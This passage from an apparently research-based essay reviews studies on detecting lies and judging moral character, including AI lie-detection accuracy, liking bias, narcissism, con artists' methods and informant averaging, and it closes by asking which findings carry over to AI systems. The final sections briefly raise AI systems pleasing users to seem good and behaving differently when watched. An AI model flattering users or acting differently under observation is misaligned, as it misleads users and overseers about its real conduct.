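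In several experiments by Levine and his co-authors, well-chosen questions or knowledge of the speaker's situation improved accuracy. They repeated some of the questioning experiments and again found large effects. In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (2022), Levine doubts that cues help much in deciding whether a particular statement is true, and recommends paying attention to what people say and the context in which they say it. Much of the evidence on questioning comes from his own group, so replications by other researchers would make it more convincing.

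The verifiability approach involves looking for details that someone could check, such as a named witness or a card payment. Its premise is that honest people offer such details to prove their case, while liars avoid them for fear of exposure. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) convert earlier results on this single cue into an accuracy of 59.7% in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*. That is better than unaided judgment, but about four in ten judgments are still wrong. The method involves judging only whether a detail could be checked, so an investigator who then calls the witness should learn considerably more.

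More elaborate methods do better. Researchers reach about 70% accuracy when they systematically score statements for features that truthful accounts tend to have. Interviewers can also make lying harder, for example by asking for the events in reverse order, which raises accuracy to about 71%, compared with 56% for a standard interview. But Loconte and colleagues warn that researchers often tested such methods on small samples, and on the same statements they had used to develop them. This inflates the reported accuracy, because a scoring rule can fit chance features of one set of statements and then fail on others.

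Vrij (2026), in *Assessing lying about opinions*, studied a technique for cases where there are no facts to check. The interviewer asks for someone's opinion, then asks them to play devil's advocate and argue the opposite. A truthful person gives their real view first and has to make up the second answer, while a liar makes up the first answer and gives their real view when playing devil's advocate. The interviewer can then compare how fully the person argued each side.

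Knowing which cues are valid may not be enough to spot lies. In *I Told You So!*, a 2026 replication and extension, people with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues were better at recognising truths but no better at recognising lies.

### AI models as lie detectors

Researchers have also trained computer models to detect lies in written or transcribed statements. Loconte and colleagues reviewed 25 years of this work and combined the results of 3,653 models. Average accuracy was 74.4% when half the statements were lies. This is far better than the 54% that unaided people achieve, but only slightly better than the best manual methods. In Hannah's example, a model that was equally accurate on lies and truths would flag about 37 of the 50 lies and 243 of the 950 truths, so only 13% of the statements it flagged would be lies.

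The 74.4% figure may also overstate how accurate the models would be in practice. Only about one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. Many models learned from a collection of hotel reviews in which the genuine ones came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers. A model can do well on that collection by learning how the two groups write, without learning anything about lying. Testing models on a different set of statements lowered accuracy by nearly 5 percentage points on average, and in some studies a model that could detect false opinions did no better than chance on false intentions. The review covered only lies told by people, so its figures don't apply to AI judges that read transcripts of AI systems.

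Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, were slightly less accurate than simple statistical models in the studies that Loconte and colleagues reviewed. This is probably because researchers mostly asked the language models for a verdict instead of training them for the task. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that larger language models tended to call statements truthful and were not notably more accurate than smaller ones.

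In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested whether language models judge deception better when given research on it. They gave four models the core principles of seven theories of deception, one at a time, and asked for verdicts on 700 statements, including hotel reviews, court testimony and students' denials that they had cheated in a trivia game. In half the trials, the models also had access to passages from the research literature.

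Across 39,200 verdicts, the models were right 54.6% of the time, almost exactly the human average, and the passages made no difference to accuracy. One of the models, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, so newer ones might do better. Accuracy varied only a little with the choice of theory, from 50.9% to 58.8%, but the models called 88.1% of the statements true when they followed truth-default theory and only 32.2% when they followed the verifiability approach. An insurer that used such a model to screen claims could make it accept most claims or reject most of them by changing its instructions, with little effect on its ability to pick out the liars.

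## Why do charming and manipulative people pass as good?

An honest manner makes a person's statements more believable, and charm can improve their whole reputation. People who like someone tend to think well of that person's morals too, which is one form of the halo effect. Helzer and colleagues found little sign of this among friends and relatives, but nearly all of these raters liked the person they were rating. An experiment can test the effect better by varying how much people like the same stranger.

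### Liking someone and judging their morals

*The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments* (Bocian, Myslinska Szarek and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 601 British adults answered 17 questions about their tastes, such as whether they preferred reality shows or sitcoms. They then read a supervisor's assessment of an employee. In one version the employee had altered a job sheet to hide being late, in another the employee always admitted to being late, and the third didn't mention morality. Participants then saw the employee's answers to the taste questions, which the researchers had made up to either match the participant's answers on 14 of the 17 questions or differ on 14. They rated how trustworthy, fair, just, considerate and reliable the employee was, from 1 to 7.

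In the other study, 653 people in Poland watched recordings of an actress, believing they were on a live video call with a woman who had to guess which emotions they were acting out. The actress either copied each expression or kept her face still, and copying made people like her considerably more. The participants then read one of the three assessments and rated her morals. The table gives the average ratings from both studies.

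| | Admits to lateness | No moral information | Falsified job sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shares the judge's tastes** | 4.91 | 4.33 | 2.88 |
| **Has different tastes** | 4.80 | 4.05 | 2.67 |
| **Copies the judge's expressions** | 5.77 | 5.04 | 3.59 |
| **Keeps a still face** | 5.18 | 3.98 | 2.53 |

Shared tastes raised moral ratings by 0.28 points on average. Falsifying the job sheet lowered them by 1.42 points compared with the assessment that left morality out, about five times the effect of shared tastes. Admitting lateness raised them by only 0.67 points, so participants gave more weight to bad conduct than to good.

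Liking had a larger effect in the video study. People rated the woman 1.06 points higher when she copied their expressions than when she kept a still face, whether they knew nothing about her conduct or knew that she had falsified a record. The friendly falsifier got 3.59, not far below the 3.98 for a still-faced woman with nothing against her. Knowing about the falsification lowered both women's ratings a great deal, but by the same amount, so it did not reduce the advantage of being friendly, although Bocian and colleagues conclude that moral information limited the influence of liking. Part of that advantage may not have come from liking. Someone who keeps a still face while a stranger acts out surprise and anger may seem unhelpful, and the researchers accept that people could have taken the copying as cooperation.

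In a third study, with 398 British adults, Bocian and colleagues varied whether participants learned about the employee's tastes or conduct first. Participants who saw the tastes first rated an employee who shared their tastes at 4.95 and one who didn't at 4.37. After they read about the falsified job sheet, their ratings fell by about two points and the difference between the two employees disappeared. Participants were also less sure of judgments based on tastes alone (4.07 on a scale from 0 to 8) than of those based on conduct (5.45). The researchers think people give up an impression based on liking more easily because they hold it less firmly.

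The other participants read about the falsified job sheet first. After learning the employee's tastes, they rated the employee about 0.7 points higher, whether those tastes matched their own or were the opposite, so liking can't explain the change. Perhaps any harmless detail about a wrongdoer makes people judge them a little less harshly.

A clear report of bad conduct can therefore outweigh mild charm, even when the charm comes first. But the participants received that report without having to look for it, from a supervisor they had no reason to doubt, and it was about a stranger they would never meet. A woman who hears that her husband has been stealing has to decide whether to believe it, and believing it could end her marriage. Bocian and colleagues cite research in which people justified acts such as theft and sexual harassment when the offender was someone close to them. Liking matters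 most when people know little about how someone behaves, as is usual at a first meeting. It could also help AI systems that please their users pass as good.

### Why narcissistic people make a good first impression

Some people are unusually good at getting strangers to like them. Researchers have studied this mostly in connection with narcissism, a combination of an inflated self-image, self-centredness and a sense of entitlement. Everyone has some degree of it, and questionnaires measure how much.

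Back, Schmukle and Egloff (2010), in *Why are narcissists so charming at first sight?*, had 73 psychology students who were just starting university briefly introduce themselves and judge one another. The more narcissistic students were more popular. The most attractive part of narcissism was a readiness to exploit other people and a belief that one deserves special treatment, which is also the part that does the most harm later.

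Scientific American's *Why Do Narcissists Lose Popularity Over Time?* attributes narcissists' popularity to neat and flashy clothes, self-assured behaviour, charming glances and witty remarks. The students who were most ready to exploit others showed these cues most strongly and were also the most likely to dislike everyone else in the group.

Back and colleagues measured how much students liked one another, not how honest they thought one another to be. The experiments with shared tastes and copied expressions suggest that the more popular students would also have been rated somewhat more moral. But Kentrou and colleagues' results suggest that a charming person may get most people in a group to like them without gaining a shared reputation for honesty.

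### Does the charm wear off?

In a 1998 study, Delroy Paulhus had small groups of strangers meet for a 20-minute discussion each week for seven weeks. After the first meeting, group members described the more narcissistic people as confident, entertaining and intelligent. After the seventh meeting, they rated the same people much higher on arrogance, bragging and hostility.

Paulhus was studying self-enhancers, people who see themselves more favourably than the evidence warrants, for example by rating their own personality higher than observers do. According to a University of British Columbia overview, they keep this flattering view even when they answer anonymously, so they are deceiving themselves as well as others. A listener watching them for signs of lying would therefore have no lie to detect.

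To explain this change of opinion, Back, Kuefner and colleagues (2013), in *Narcissistic admiration and rivalry*, divided narcissism into two strategies for keeping up a grand view of oneself. Admiration means seeking praise by being charming and seeming special, while rivalry means putting other people down. The two tend to go together, so someone who charms colleagues with stories in the first week may also sneer at their ideas by the fourth.

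*Behavioral processes underlying the decline of narcissists' popularity over time* (Leckelt et al., 2015) followed 311 students in a laboratory for three weeks. The students introduced themselves, later worked in teams, and finally played a game in which they discussed one another's personalities. More narcissistic students were popular at first but became less popular over time. The admiration aspect of narcissism explained their early popularity, but it mattered less as the weeks passed, while the rivalry aspect mattered more. By the end, the other students considered them untrustworthy.

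In Funder's terms, the later sessions gave the judges more relevant behaviour to see. A self-introduction gives a person the chance to show confidence and wit, but hardly any chance to take credit for someone else's work. Teamwork does give them that chance, and may reveal such behaviour quickly. In *Narcissism in Action*, Bush-Evans, Hart and colleagues (2025) gave 101 people in 23 small teams an hour to solve puzzles and get out of an escape room. Teammates saw people high in narcissistic rivalry as aggressive and lazy. They saw people high in narcissistic admiration as confident, though those people overestimated how much their teammates liked them.

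Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues also found in a meta-analysis that charm fades. Other people thought better of those who overrated themselves at first meeting, but not after long acquaintance. The result also depended on what people exaggerated. Informants saw those who overrated their own competence and power as capable but less warm and moral, whereas they rated people who overrated their own warmth and kindness higher on these qualities. Some of these people may have been kinder than average and only exaggerated by how much. Even so, someone who claims to be caring may keep a good reputation for longer than someone who boasts about being clever, which soon annoys people.

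Outside the laboratory the pattern is less regular. Küfner, Niemeyer and colleagues followed 126 students in everyday university life and found that narcissism was unrelated to popularity overall, although antagonistic behaviour made some students less popular later. Unlike members of a laboratory group, students in a large group can choose whom they spend time with and avoid anyone they find tiresome.

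*From Spark to Strain?* (Seidman and Chopik, 2026) tested whether a narcissistic partner's charm wears off in romantic couples. If it does, the other partner should start out happier than most people and become unhappy faster. The study used a German survey that asked 5,869 couples once a year, for up to six years, how satisfied they were with their relationship. People whose partners were high in rivalry were less satisfied on average, but their satisfaction did not fall faster than other people's. Admiration made no detectable difference. Neither trait affected the rate of decline among 533 couples who had been together for about a year or less.

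The survey may have started too late to catch the change. The couples had been together for more than eight years on average, and even the new couples had been together for six and a half months. In work by the psychologist W. Keith Campbell, mentioned in Scientific American, relationships with narcissists declined sharply after only four months. Seidman and Chopik also included only couples who were still together at a second yearly survey, so anyone who quickly saw through a new partner and left was missing from the data. Their result is good evidence that charm doesn't wear off gradually over many years of marriage, but it can't show what happens in the first few weeks, the period most of the laboratory studies covered.

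### Psychopathic traits in prison and at work

Narcissistic people want others to admire them, and many make little effort to hide it. People with psychopathic traits, who have little empathy or remorse and act on impulse, may have more to hide. Clinicians usually measure these traits with psychologist Robert Hare's checklist, which they score from 0 to 40 using an interview and the person's records.

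Stephen Porter, Leanne ten Brinke and Kevin Wilson (2009) examined the files of 310 men who had served at least two years in Canadian prisons. The 90 men with high scores on the psychopathy checklist had committed more offences than the others and did worse once they were out, yet they had been about two and a half times as likely to get conditional release.

Porter and colleagues suspect that these men won release by convincingly faking remorse. This is plausible, but a study of files can't establish it, because the researchers did not watch the hearings or vary how charming a prisoner was. Men with long criminal records may also have learned from experience what a parole board wants to hear.

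The result is compatible with the experiments in which a falsified job sheet outweighed liking, even though a parole board knows about much worse conduct than that. The board already knows that every applicant has committed a crime, and has to decide whether this one has changed. His criminal record doesn't show whether he has, and his behaviour in prison helps only a little, since guards are watching and he has a strong reason to behave. So the board relies partly on what he says about himself, and a man without remorse can learn to say the right things.

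Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Hare (2010) studied psychopathic traits in 203 managers and other professionals whose companies had chosen them for management development programmes. Babiak scored each person on the checklist, and the researchers compared the scores with the companies' ratings. People with more psychopathic traits got better ratings for charisma and presentation, which covered creativity, strategic thinking and communication. They got worse ratings for responsibility and performance, which covered teamwork, management skills and accomplishments.

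These companies therefore had evidence both for and against their charming managers. Someone had noticed and recorded that a manager was a poor team player, but the company still picked him as worth developing. The problem came at the last step of Funder's model, in how the company used the evidence.

The way the companies chose people may have produced part of this pattern. If a company sends managers on the programme for either performing very well or making a brilliant impression, those who get in with poor results will mostly be charming, even if charm and performance are unrelated among managers in general. Only about 4% of the sample reached the usual research threshold for psychopathy, so the findings mostly concern people with a few such traits. The researchers also didn't ask whether colleagues thought these people were honest, so the study shows that charm can coexist with a poor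 work record, but not that it leads people to think someone is good.

### How confidence tricksters control the evidence

A narcissist or a psychopathic manager may give a false impression without planning to, but confidence tricksters do it deliberately. To succeed, they have to disrupt the four-step process by which, in Funder's model, people reach an accurate judgment of someone.

In romance fraud, a well-studied example, a criminal pretends to fall in love with someone online and then asks for money. Monica Whitty (2013) interviewed 20 victims and divided the crime into stages. It typically begins when someone hoping to find an ideal partner comes across a profile that seems to offer one. The fraudster then builds trust and intimacy, and only later invents a crisis that requires money.

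Suppose Ruth meets "Daniel" on a dating site and wants to know whether he is honest and cares about her. He writes to her every morning for two months and remembers her daughter's exams. Ruth takes this as a sign of kindness, but it is very weak evidence, because a fraudster would do the same. The messages take him little effort, and he may be sending similar ones to a dozen other people.

A trickster can also supply evidence that looks much stronger. Daniel might borrow £200 and pay it back within the week. An honest man would repay it, but so would a thief who hoped to borrow £20,000 next, so Ruth can't tell from the repayment which he is. In *The Big Con* (1940), the linguist David Maurer described how American swindlers did the same with a rigged bet. They first let the victim win a modest sum, which they called the "convincer", before he put up the money they were after.

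Daniel also controls what Ruth sees of his behaviour. She sees only what he types. He has told her that he works on an oil rig with a poor connection, to explain why he never makes a video call. She can't watch him with a waiter or an ex-wife, or on a day when he is tired and doesn't get what he wants. A customer or a stocktake could at least expose Tom, the shop assistant in the earlier example.

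Ruth might still notice that Daniel's stories don't make sense, so he tries to keep her from examining them. Frank Stajano and Paul Wilson (2011) analysed scams that a British television programme had re-created with members of the public. Their list of principles includes distraction and time pressure. If Daniel says that a hospital needs payment in gift cards tonight, Ruth will be thinking about his injury and the deadline, and may not ask why a hospital would want gift cards.

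Even if she notices something odd, she already likes him by the time she interprets it. The oil rig is an innocent explanation for the missing video calls. Each explanation is believable enough by itself, and truth bias makes it easy to accept. She would notice how many there are only if she considered them together.

Other people could still correct Ruth's judgment. A sister who has never exchanged a message with Daniel isn't fond of him, and may know that this kind of fraud is common. In the Social Relations Model, Ruth's high opinion of Daniel is largely specific to the two of them, so a second judge wouldn't share it. Fraudsters therefore have good reason to keep their victims from consulting others. Cassandra Cross, Molly Dragiewicz and Kelly Richards (2018) interviewed 21 Australian victims of romance fraud and found that offenders used many of the methods of psychological abuse known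 from research on violent relationships, including isolating victims and monopolising their time.

Some tricksters go further and create false agreement by supplying the other judges themselves. Maurer described swindlers who ran fake betting shops in which the clerks and all the other customers were accomplices. A victim who looked around for reassurance saw a room full of people placing large bets and collecting their winnings. Fake reviews and references serve the same purpose today.

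These accounts come mostly from small numbers of victims recalling what happened, and from criminals who liked to tell stories about their skill. They describe the methods well but can't show how often each one works or which matters most. They do explain why intelligent people fall for such frauds. Ruth, like the bad-tempered boss in Funder's example, has only the evidence that others let her see.

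### Are manipulative people usually found out?

*Assessing the dark personality traits with observer reports*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Rico-Bordera, Pineda and colleagues, found that manipulative people are not very good at hiding their nature from those around them. It combined 24 studies with 7,022 participants who had rated their own dark traits and had also been rated by others. The traits were narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, which is a cold and calculating willingness to manipulate people for personal gain.

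Self-other agreement was .47 for psychopathy, .44 for narcissism and .41 for Machiavellianism. By Funder's conversion, self-ratings and others' ratings would match about 70 to 74 times in 100. Agreement was well above the .20 that Helzer and colleagues found for honesty. Rico-Bordera and colleagues had thought agreement on the three traits might be low, because few people want to admit to them.

Agreement on psychopathy and Machiavellianism was also higher when the observer knew the person better. The difference for narcissism was too small to be sure of, perhaps because narcissistic people behave much the same with everyone. The table gives the correlations from four of the studies.

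| Who rated the target | Psychopathy | Narcissism | Machiavellianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strangers on Facebook** | .09 | .18 | .12 |
| **Subordinates, rating leaders** | .26 | .44 | .34 |
| **Prison workers, rating inmates** | .44 | .36 | .32 |
| **Wives and girlfriends, rating men** | .64 | .52 | .53 |

Unlike the parole boards, the prison workers saw the inmates day after day, including when the inmates wanted nothing in particular from them, and they had a fair idea of who was psychopathic. But the prisoners and the country were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

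The evidence on acquaintance is limited, despite the number of studies. Only the Facebook study had complete strangers rate psychopathy or Machiavellianism, and it involved 145 students. Results also varied widely between studies. Rico-Bordera and colleagues estimate that a new study of Machiavellianism could find a correlation anywhere from .14 to .67.

A bigger difficulty is that the criterion for accuracy was the target's self-rating. Many people with dark traits seem willing to describe themselves frankly. Scientific American mentions research by Erika Carlson and colleagues in which narcissists called themselves arrogant and were often proud of it. But if a man hides his manipulative side from his wife and also denies it on the questionnaire, both of them rate him low, and the study counts their ratings as agreement. The most successful deceivers would therefore raise the correlation.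 The meta-analysis shows that people can often recognise dark traits in someone who admits to them, but it is less informative about people who deny them.

Most participants were also students or members of the public who had volunteered. A student who scores high on Machiavellianism may flatter a lecturer to get an essay extension, but he probably has neither the skill nor the need to keep up a false identity for months.

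Stories about famous con artists have the opposite bias. People become known as con artists only after fooling someone, so those who tried and failed are missing from the record. Judging only from these stories, we would conclude that manipulators are nearly irresistible. The record also leaves out con artists who were never caught, and they may be better at deception than the famous ones.

Studies of victims have the same gap. If a fraudster messages 2,000 people and ten of them eventually send money, the other 1,990 ignored him, grew suspicious or lost interest. Researchers who study victims interview only the ten. A success rate of one in 200 may be enough for the fraudster, since the messages cost him almost nothing. But a man who wants to cheat his business partner has only one person to convince, and she may have known him for years.

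## What makes a judgment of character more accurate?

Knowing someone for longer gives a person more chances to see what they are really like. This helps people judge each other, but less than one might expect, and other things also affect how accurate their judgments are.

### Closeness matters more than time

In their meta-analysis, Connelly and Ones also compared how well strangers, colleagues, friends and relatives judged the Big Five traits. The table gives the average correlation between a single rater's judgment and the target's self-rating.

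| | Strangers | Colleagues | Friends | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extraversion** | .22 | .24 | .40 | .48 |
| **Conscientiousness** | .13 | .18 | .38 | .42 |
| **Openness** | .12 | .20 | .37 | .43 |
| **Agreeableness** | .09 | .23 | .29 | .37 |
| **Emotional stability** | .08 | .14 | .33 | .43 |

Colleagues were little more accurate than strangers on four of the five traits. Yet they had typically known the person they were judging for two and a half years, nearly as long as friends had, and saw that person more often than friends did. Connelly and Ones conclude that frequent contact helps somewhat, but that large gains in accuracy require intimacy.

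Agreeableness, the trait closest to kindness, was the exception. Colleagues judged it almost as well as friends did, and even relatives reached only .37. Connelly and Ones suggest that how agreeable someone seems depends partly on the judge's taste, which knowing the person better doesn't remove.

Parents have known their children longer than almost anyone, but they agreed with their children's self-ratings less than spouses agreed with each other's (.28 against .40 for agreeableness). They may see their children too favourably, or still be describing the teenager they remember. Living together can make up for a short acquaintance. In a 2003 study by Kurtz and Sherker, after two weeks new roommates judged each other about as well as colleagues do, and better on conscientiousness. After fifteen weeks they did about as well as friends or relatives do, whether or not they got on.

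These figures may overstate how much spouses know, since a husband may partly repeat what his wife has told him about herself. The figures also don't cover honesty.

### Knowing someone and liking them

People tend to become close to those they like, and liking someone makes judgments of them less accurate. Sun and Schwitzgebel cite *Differential associations of knowing and liking with accuracy and positivity bias* (Weßels-van-Zalk, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) on this point. In the first study, 549 informants described the personalities of 73 targets and reported how well they knew and liked each one. The researchers then ran a preregistered replication with 1,352 informants and 189 targets.

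Informants who knew a person better tended to judge them more accurately, while those who liked the person more tended to rate them more flatteringly. This was true whether their ratings were compared with the person's self-rating or with ratings by peers. But informants also tended to like the people they knew well, so those with the most information were often the ones most inclined to flatter.

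The study doesn't show that liking causes the inaccuracy. Accurate knowledge can also reduce liking, as when someone discovers that a friend has been lying to her. Either way, a former flatmate or a long-standing supplier may be a better informant than a best friend. An enemy is riskier, because he may have reasons to describe the target unfairly.

### Asking more people

Another way to reduce bias is to ask several informants and average their ratings, so that their individual errors tend to cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula, used earlier to average a person's acts, also gives the reliability of an average of informants' ratings. In Helzer and colleagues' study, two informants agreed about a target's global moral character at .24, so five informants would give an average with a reliability of

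(5 × .24) / (1 + 4 × .24) = 1.20 / 1.96 ≈ .61

For the students in that study, agreement was only .08, and averaging the ratings of five informants would raise reliability to only .30. The table compares these results with extraversion, on which friends and relatives agree at about .45.

| Agreement between two informants | 3 informants | 5 informants | 10 informants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **.08** (students' moral character) | .21 | .30 | .47 |
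| **.24** (moral character, whole sample) | .49 | .61 | .76 |
| **.45** (extraversion) | .71 | .80 | .89 |

Connelly and Ones use .80 as the benchmark for a reliable average and calculate that a typical Big Five trait needs ten raters to exceed it. By the same formula, moral character would need 13 informants if agreement between them is .24 and 46 if it is .08, and few people could name even 13 others who know them well.

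Even a reliable average can be wrong. Suppose Owen once paid a sick colleague's rent for six months and everyone in his office knows about it. His honesty about money is middling, 5 on a scale from 1 to 10, but his colleagues are so impressed by his generosity that each of them adds two points. Each colleague also makes an error of their own:

| | Owen's honesty | Shared error | Individual error | Rating |
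|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Colleague 1** | 5 | +2 | +1 | 8 |
| **Colleague 2** | 5 | +2 | −2 | 5 |
| **Colleague 3** | 5 | +2 | 0 | 7 |
| **Colleague 4** | 5 | +2 | +2 | 9 |
| **Colleague 5** | 5 | +2 | −1 | 6 |
| **Average** | 5 | +2 | 0 | 7 |

Averaging removes the individual errors but leaves the two points that all five colleagues added. Asking fifty colleagues would still give a 7, and we would be more confident in it.

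The same thing happens with real judges. In Connelly and Ones's analysis, two strangers agreed about a target's agreeableness about as well as two relatives did (.27 and .25), but strangers' ratings matched the target's self-rating far less well than relatives' ratings did. The strangers had usually watched the same short scene and probably shared the same stereotypes. Averaging may also add nothing when the individual ratings have little accuracy. In *Testing perceivers' accuracy and accuracy awareness when forming personality impressions from faces* (Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024), about 32 students rated each of 140 women's photographs on the Big Five. Even the average ratings were unrelated to the women's self-ratings, with correlations between −.08 and .09.

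It therefore helps to choose informants who are unlikely to make the same mistake. Sun and Schwitzgebel recommend asking people who know the target in different roles, such as a friend, a romantic partner and a coworker. They may agree less than three coworkers would, because each sees a different side of the target, and the formula would then give their average a lower reliability. But a good deed at the office is less likely to affect all three ratings. Anyone comparing two people should also ask the same kinds of informant about both. Otherwise a mother's generous rating of one and a boss's cool rating of the other could look like a difference in character.

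### Situations that bring out honesty

Informants can report only what the person they are judging has had a chance to do. Psychologists call a situation strong if social norms make almost everyone behave alike, and weak if people are free to differ. *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment* contrasts a bus, where nearly everybody just sits, with a party, where it is easy to see who is outgoing. The best situation for judging a trait is one that brings it out. In a 2015 study by Hirschmüller and colleagues, for instance, observers judged neuroticism (the tendency to worry) more accurately after seeing people give a short speech on camera than after seeing them relaxed.

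A judgment of someone's honesty is more accurate when it is based on a situation where they could gain from being dishonest and nobody seemed likely to notice. Suppose that 80 of every 100 potential business partners are honest about money, and that 95% of the honest ones and 90% of the dishonest ones are pleasant company. Then 94 of the 100 are pleasant, and 76 of those 94, or 81%, are honest. A pleasant conversation therefore raises the chance that a partner is honest by only about one percentage point.

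Suppose a customer accidentally overpays each of the 100 partners and is unlikely to find out. If 90% of the honest partners and 30% of the dishonest ones return the money, then 72 of the 78 who return it are honest (92%), and 14 of the 22 who keep it are dishonest (64%). These percentages are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any evidence. An act is informative to the extent that honest and dishonest people differ in how often they do it.

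Returning an overpayment is better evidence of a partner's honesty when the sum is worth keeping and he could keep it unnoticed. A dishonest partner would lose almost nothing by returning a few pence, and he would return a larger sum to avoid a scene if the customer were counting the money in front of him. Sun and Schwitzgebel similarly argue that someone who follows rules mainly to avoid punishment will cheat when he thinks he can get away with it, whereas someone who cares about fairness will be honest more reliably.

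In Funder's terms, though, the most relevant behaviour is often the least available. Like many lies, it may be discovered only later, for example when a new bookkeeper goes through the old accounts. The best people to ask are therefore those who could have found out afterwards. Even then, returning an overpayment is a single act, and like Daniel's repayment of the £200, it could be bait.

Some conversations reveal more than others. Tera Letzring and colleagues found in 2006 that strangers who could talk about whatever they liked judged one another more accurately than those who had less freedom to chat. Bringing someone who mostly listens may also help. In *Looking at the Same Interaction and Seeing Something Different*, people who watched a conversation judged conscientiousness and openness more accurately than those who took part.

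### Are some people good judges?

Letzring (2008) studied strangers who met in groups of three and talked without a set task. The more accurate judges of personality tended to be more socially skilled, more agreeable and better adjusted. People who only watched the conversations were also more accurate when more of the people talking were good judges, apparently because the good judges led the others to reveal more of themselves. Good judgment may therefore depend not only on noticing and interpreting what people do, but also partly on putting them at ease, which the short-tempered boss in Funder's example fails to do.

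Judges differ only slightly in accuracy, however. *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment* describes a study of 380 people in which Lauren Human and Jeremy Biesanz estimated how much accuracy varied among judges and among the people being judged. The standard deviation was .04 for judges and .20 for the people they judged, so accuracy depended far more on who was being judged. People who are easy to judge behave consistently, and acquaintances from different parts of their lives describe them similarly.

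The judge's skill also matters less when a target is hard to read. *Reassessing the good judge of personality* (2019) found in four large samples that good judges had an advantage mainly with people who were easy to judge. Good judges have little to work with when a target gives few cues. Intuition is therefore less reliable for spotting con artists, who work hard to be difficult to read.

A judge's personality sometimes affects accuracy only at first. Cochran (2017) had pairs of students who had never met judge each other after 3 minutes and again after 45. More outgoing and agreeable students were more accurate the first time but not the second. In research by Hartung and Renner, people who were more curious about others judged extraversion and openness more accurately, but not agreeableness or conscientiousness, which matter more to someone choosing a business partner.

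Some good judges may also succeed mainly by thinking well of people, since most people are fairly honest and kind. Like always predicting cooperation, this doesn't help identify the few who aren't. *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* lists as open questions whether good judgment is a consistent ability and whether people can learn it.

### How sure people are

People who often misjudge character could still make good decisions if they knew which of their impressions to trust. Jaeger and colleagues tested whether people know this in the study of women's photographs by asking the 223 students how confident they were in each rating. The most accurate student, and the student whose confidence best matched their accuracy, would each win a €50 voucher. The students' average confidence was 6.3 out of 9. They were no more accurate on the ratings they felt more confident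 about, and the more confident students were no more accurate than the others.

In a second study, 423 American online workers saw 90 pairs of faces and chose the more extraverted person in each. After each choice, they could keep ten coins or bet them, doubling the coins if they were right and losing them if they were wrong. They were right 51% of the time, and no more often when they bet. Afterwards, they guessed on average that they had judged 63% of the pairs correctly, although the researchers had reminded them that about half would be right by chance. Of the participants, 84% overestimated their accuracy.

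This was a hard test of whether people know when they are right, because judges who are almost always guessing make few good judgments to recognise. But in the first study some women were easier to judge than others, and the students weren't reliably more confident about those women. People may have a better sense of when they are right about someone they have known for years, but feeling very certain about a first impression is poor evidence that it is correct. Confidence in first impressions is also common. In a survey that Jaeger and colleagues cite, 69% of American respondents and 47% of Japanese respondents thought they could tell how kind people were from their faces.

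### A long dinner or three references?

Suppose Ines is considering going into business with Owen. She can take him to a long dinner or speak to three people who have worked with him. The evidence allows a rough comparison of the two options for one moral trait, agreeableness.

In Carney and colleagues' experiment, judges who watched five minutes of conversation reached an accuracy of .21 for agreeableness, or about 60 right in 100 by Funder's conversion. A whole evening might do somewhat better, but Owen will be on his best behaviour throughout. A single colleague reaches .23 in Connelly and Ones's analysis, which is hardly any better. The gain comes from asking three. Two colleagues agree about agreeableness at .29, so the average of three colleagues' ratings should match Owen's self-rating at

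.23 × √(3 / (1 + 2 × .29)) ≈ .32

or about 66 right in 100. The two criteria differ slightly, so the comparison is approximate. Bringing two friends to the dinner wouldn't close the gap in the same way, because all three would be judging the same performance.

The calculation holds only if the references make different mistakes. If all three depend on Owen for work, they may all praise him too highly, and averaging won't remove that error. Ines would do better to choose a supplier who had to wait for his money, an employee who has since left, and a former partner who divided the profits with him. These people have different interests, and each has seen how Owen behaves when he stands to lose by being honest.

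Three ratings of Owen's honesty would be of little use, since Helzer and colleagues' informants agreed about honesty at only .09. Ines should instead ask people what happened when they dealt with him. The supplier knows whether Owen paid in full in a bad year. The former partner may have found a mistake in the final accounts and know whether Owen had already pointed it out. Asking Owen at the dinner about his past businesses and who kept the books can help her find out whom to call.

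## Which of these findings carry over to AI systems?

People judge AI systems with the same habits they use to judge other people, so findings about judges, such as the halo effect and truth bias, have a good chance of carrying over. Findings about the people being judged may not carry over. A judge can assume that a colleague is the same person at dinner as in the office and has something to lose if caught cheating, but can't safely assume either about a chatbot.

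### What character means for a language model

Moral character in people includes thoughts and feelings as well as actions. Nobody knows whether language models feel anything, but researchers can study their behavior without settling that question. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) study dispositions, the underlying tendencies that shape responses in social situations. A model's moral character can likewise mean its stable tendencies to behave in morally good or bad ways across many contexts. On this definition, an honest model usually gives accurate information and admits what it hasn't done, even when a misleading answer would please the user more.

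This definition leaves out motives, such as those of the man who hands in a wallet only because a camera is on him. But researchers can partly make up for this by testing a model both with and without signs that someone is watching.

Some researchers doubt that the comparison with people works at all. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, checked models' answers to personality tests against six defining characteristics of personality and found that the answers fully met none of them. By contrast, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) describes a study in which researchers could reliably test and precisely shape the personalities of 18 models. Both findings can be right, because a test can give repeatable results for a model without measuring what it measures in a person.

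### How training shapes the impression a model makes

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, which includes the words of kind people, liars and fictional villains. *Desired behaviors*, an article on the ethics of machine learning, quotes engineers who point out that this goal differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers therefore train the model further, often by having people rate its answers and then making it more likely to give the kinds they prefer. If raters prefer warm answers to curt ones, the model will give more warm answers, whether or not they are more accurate.

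Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave personality questionnaires to six models before and after this further training. Afterwards, the models' answers scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and varied about 40% less when the researchers repeated the questions.

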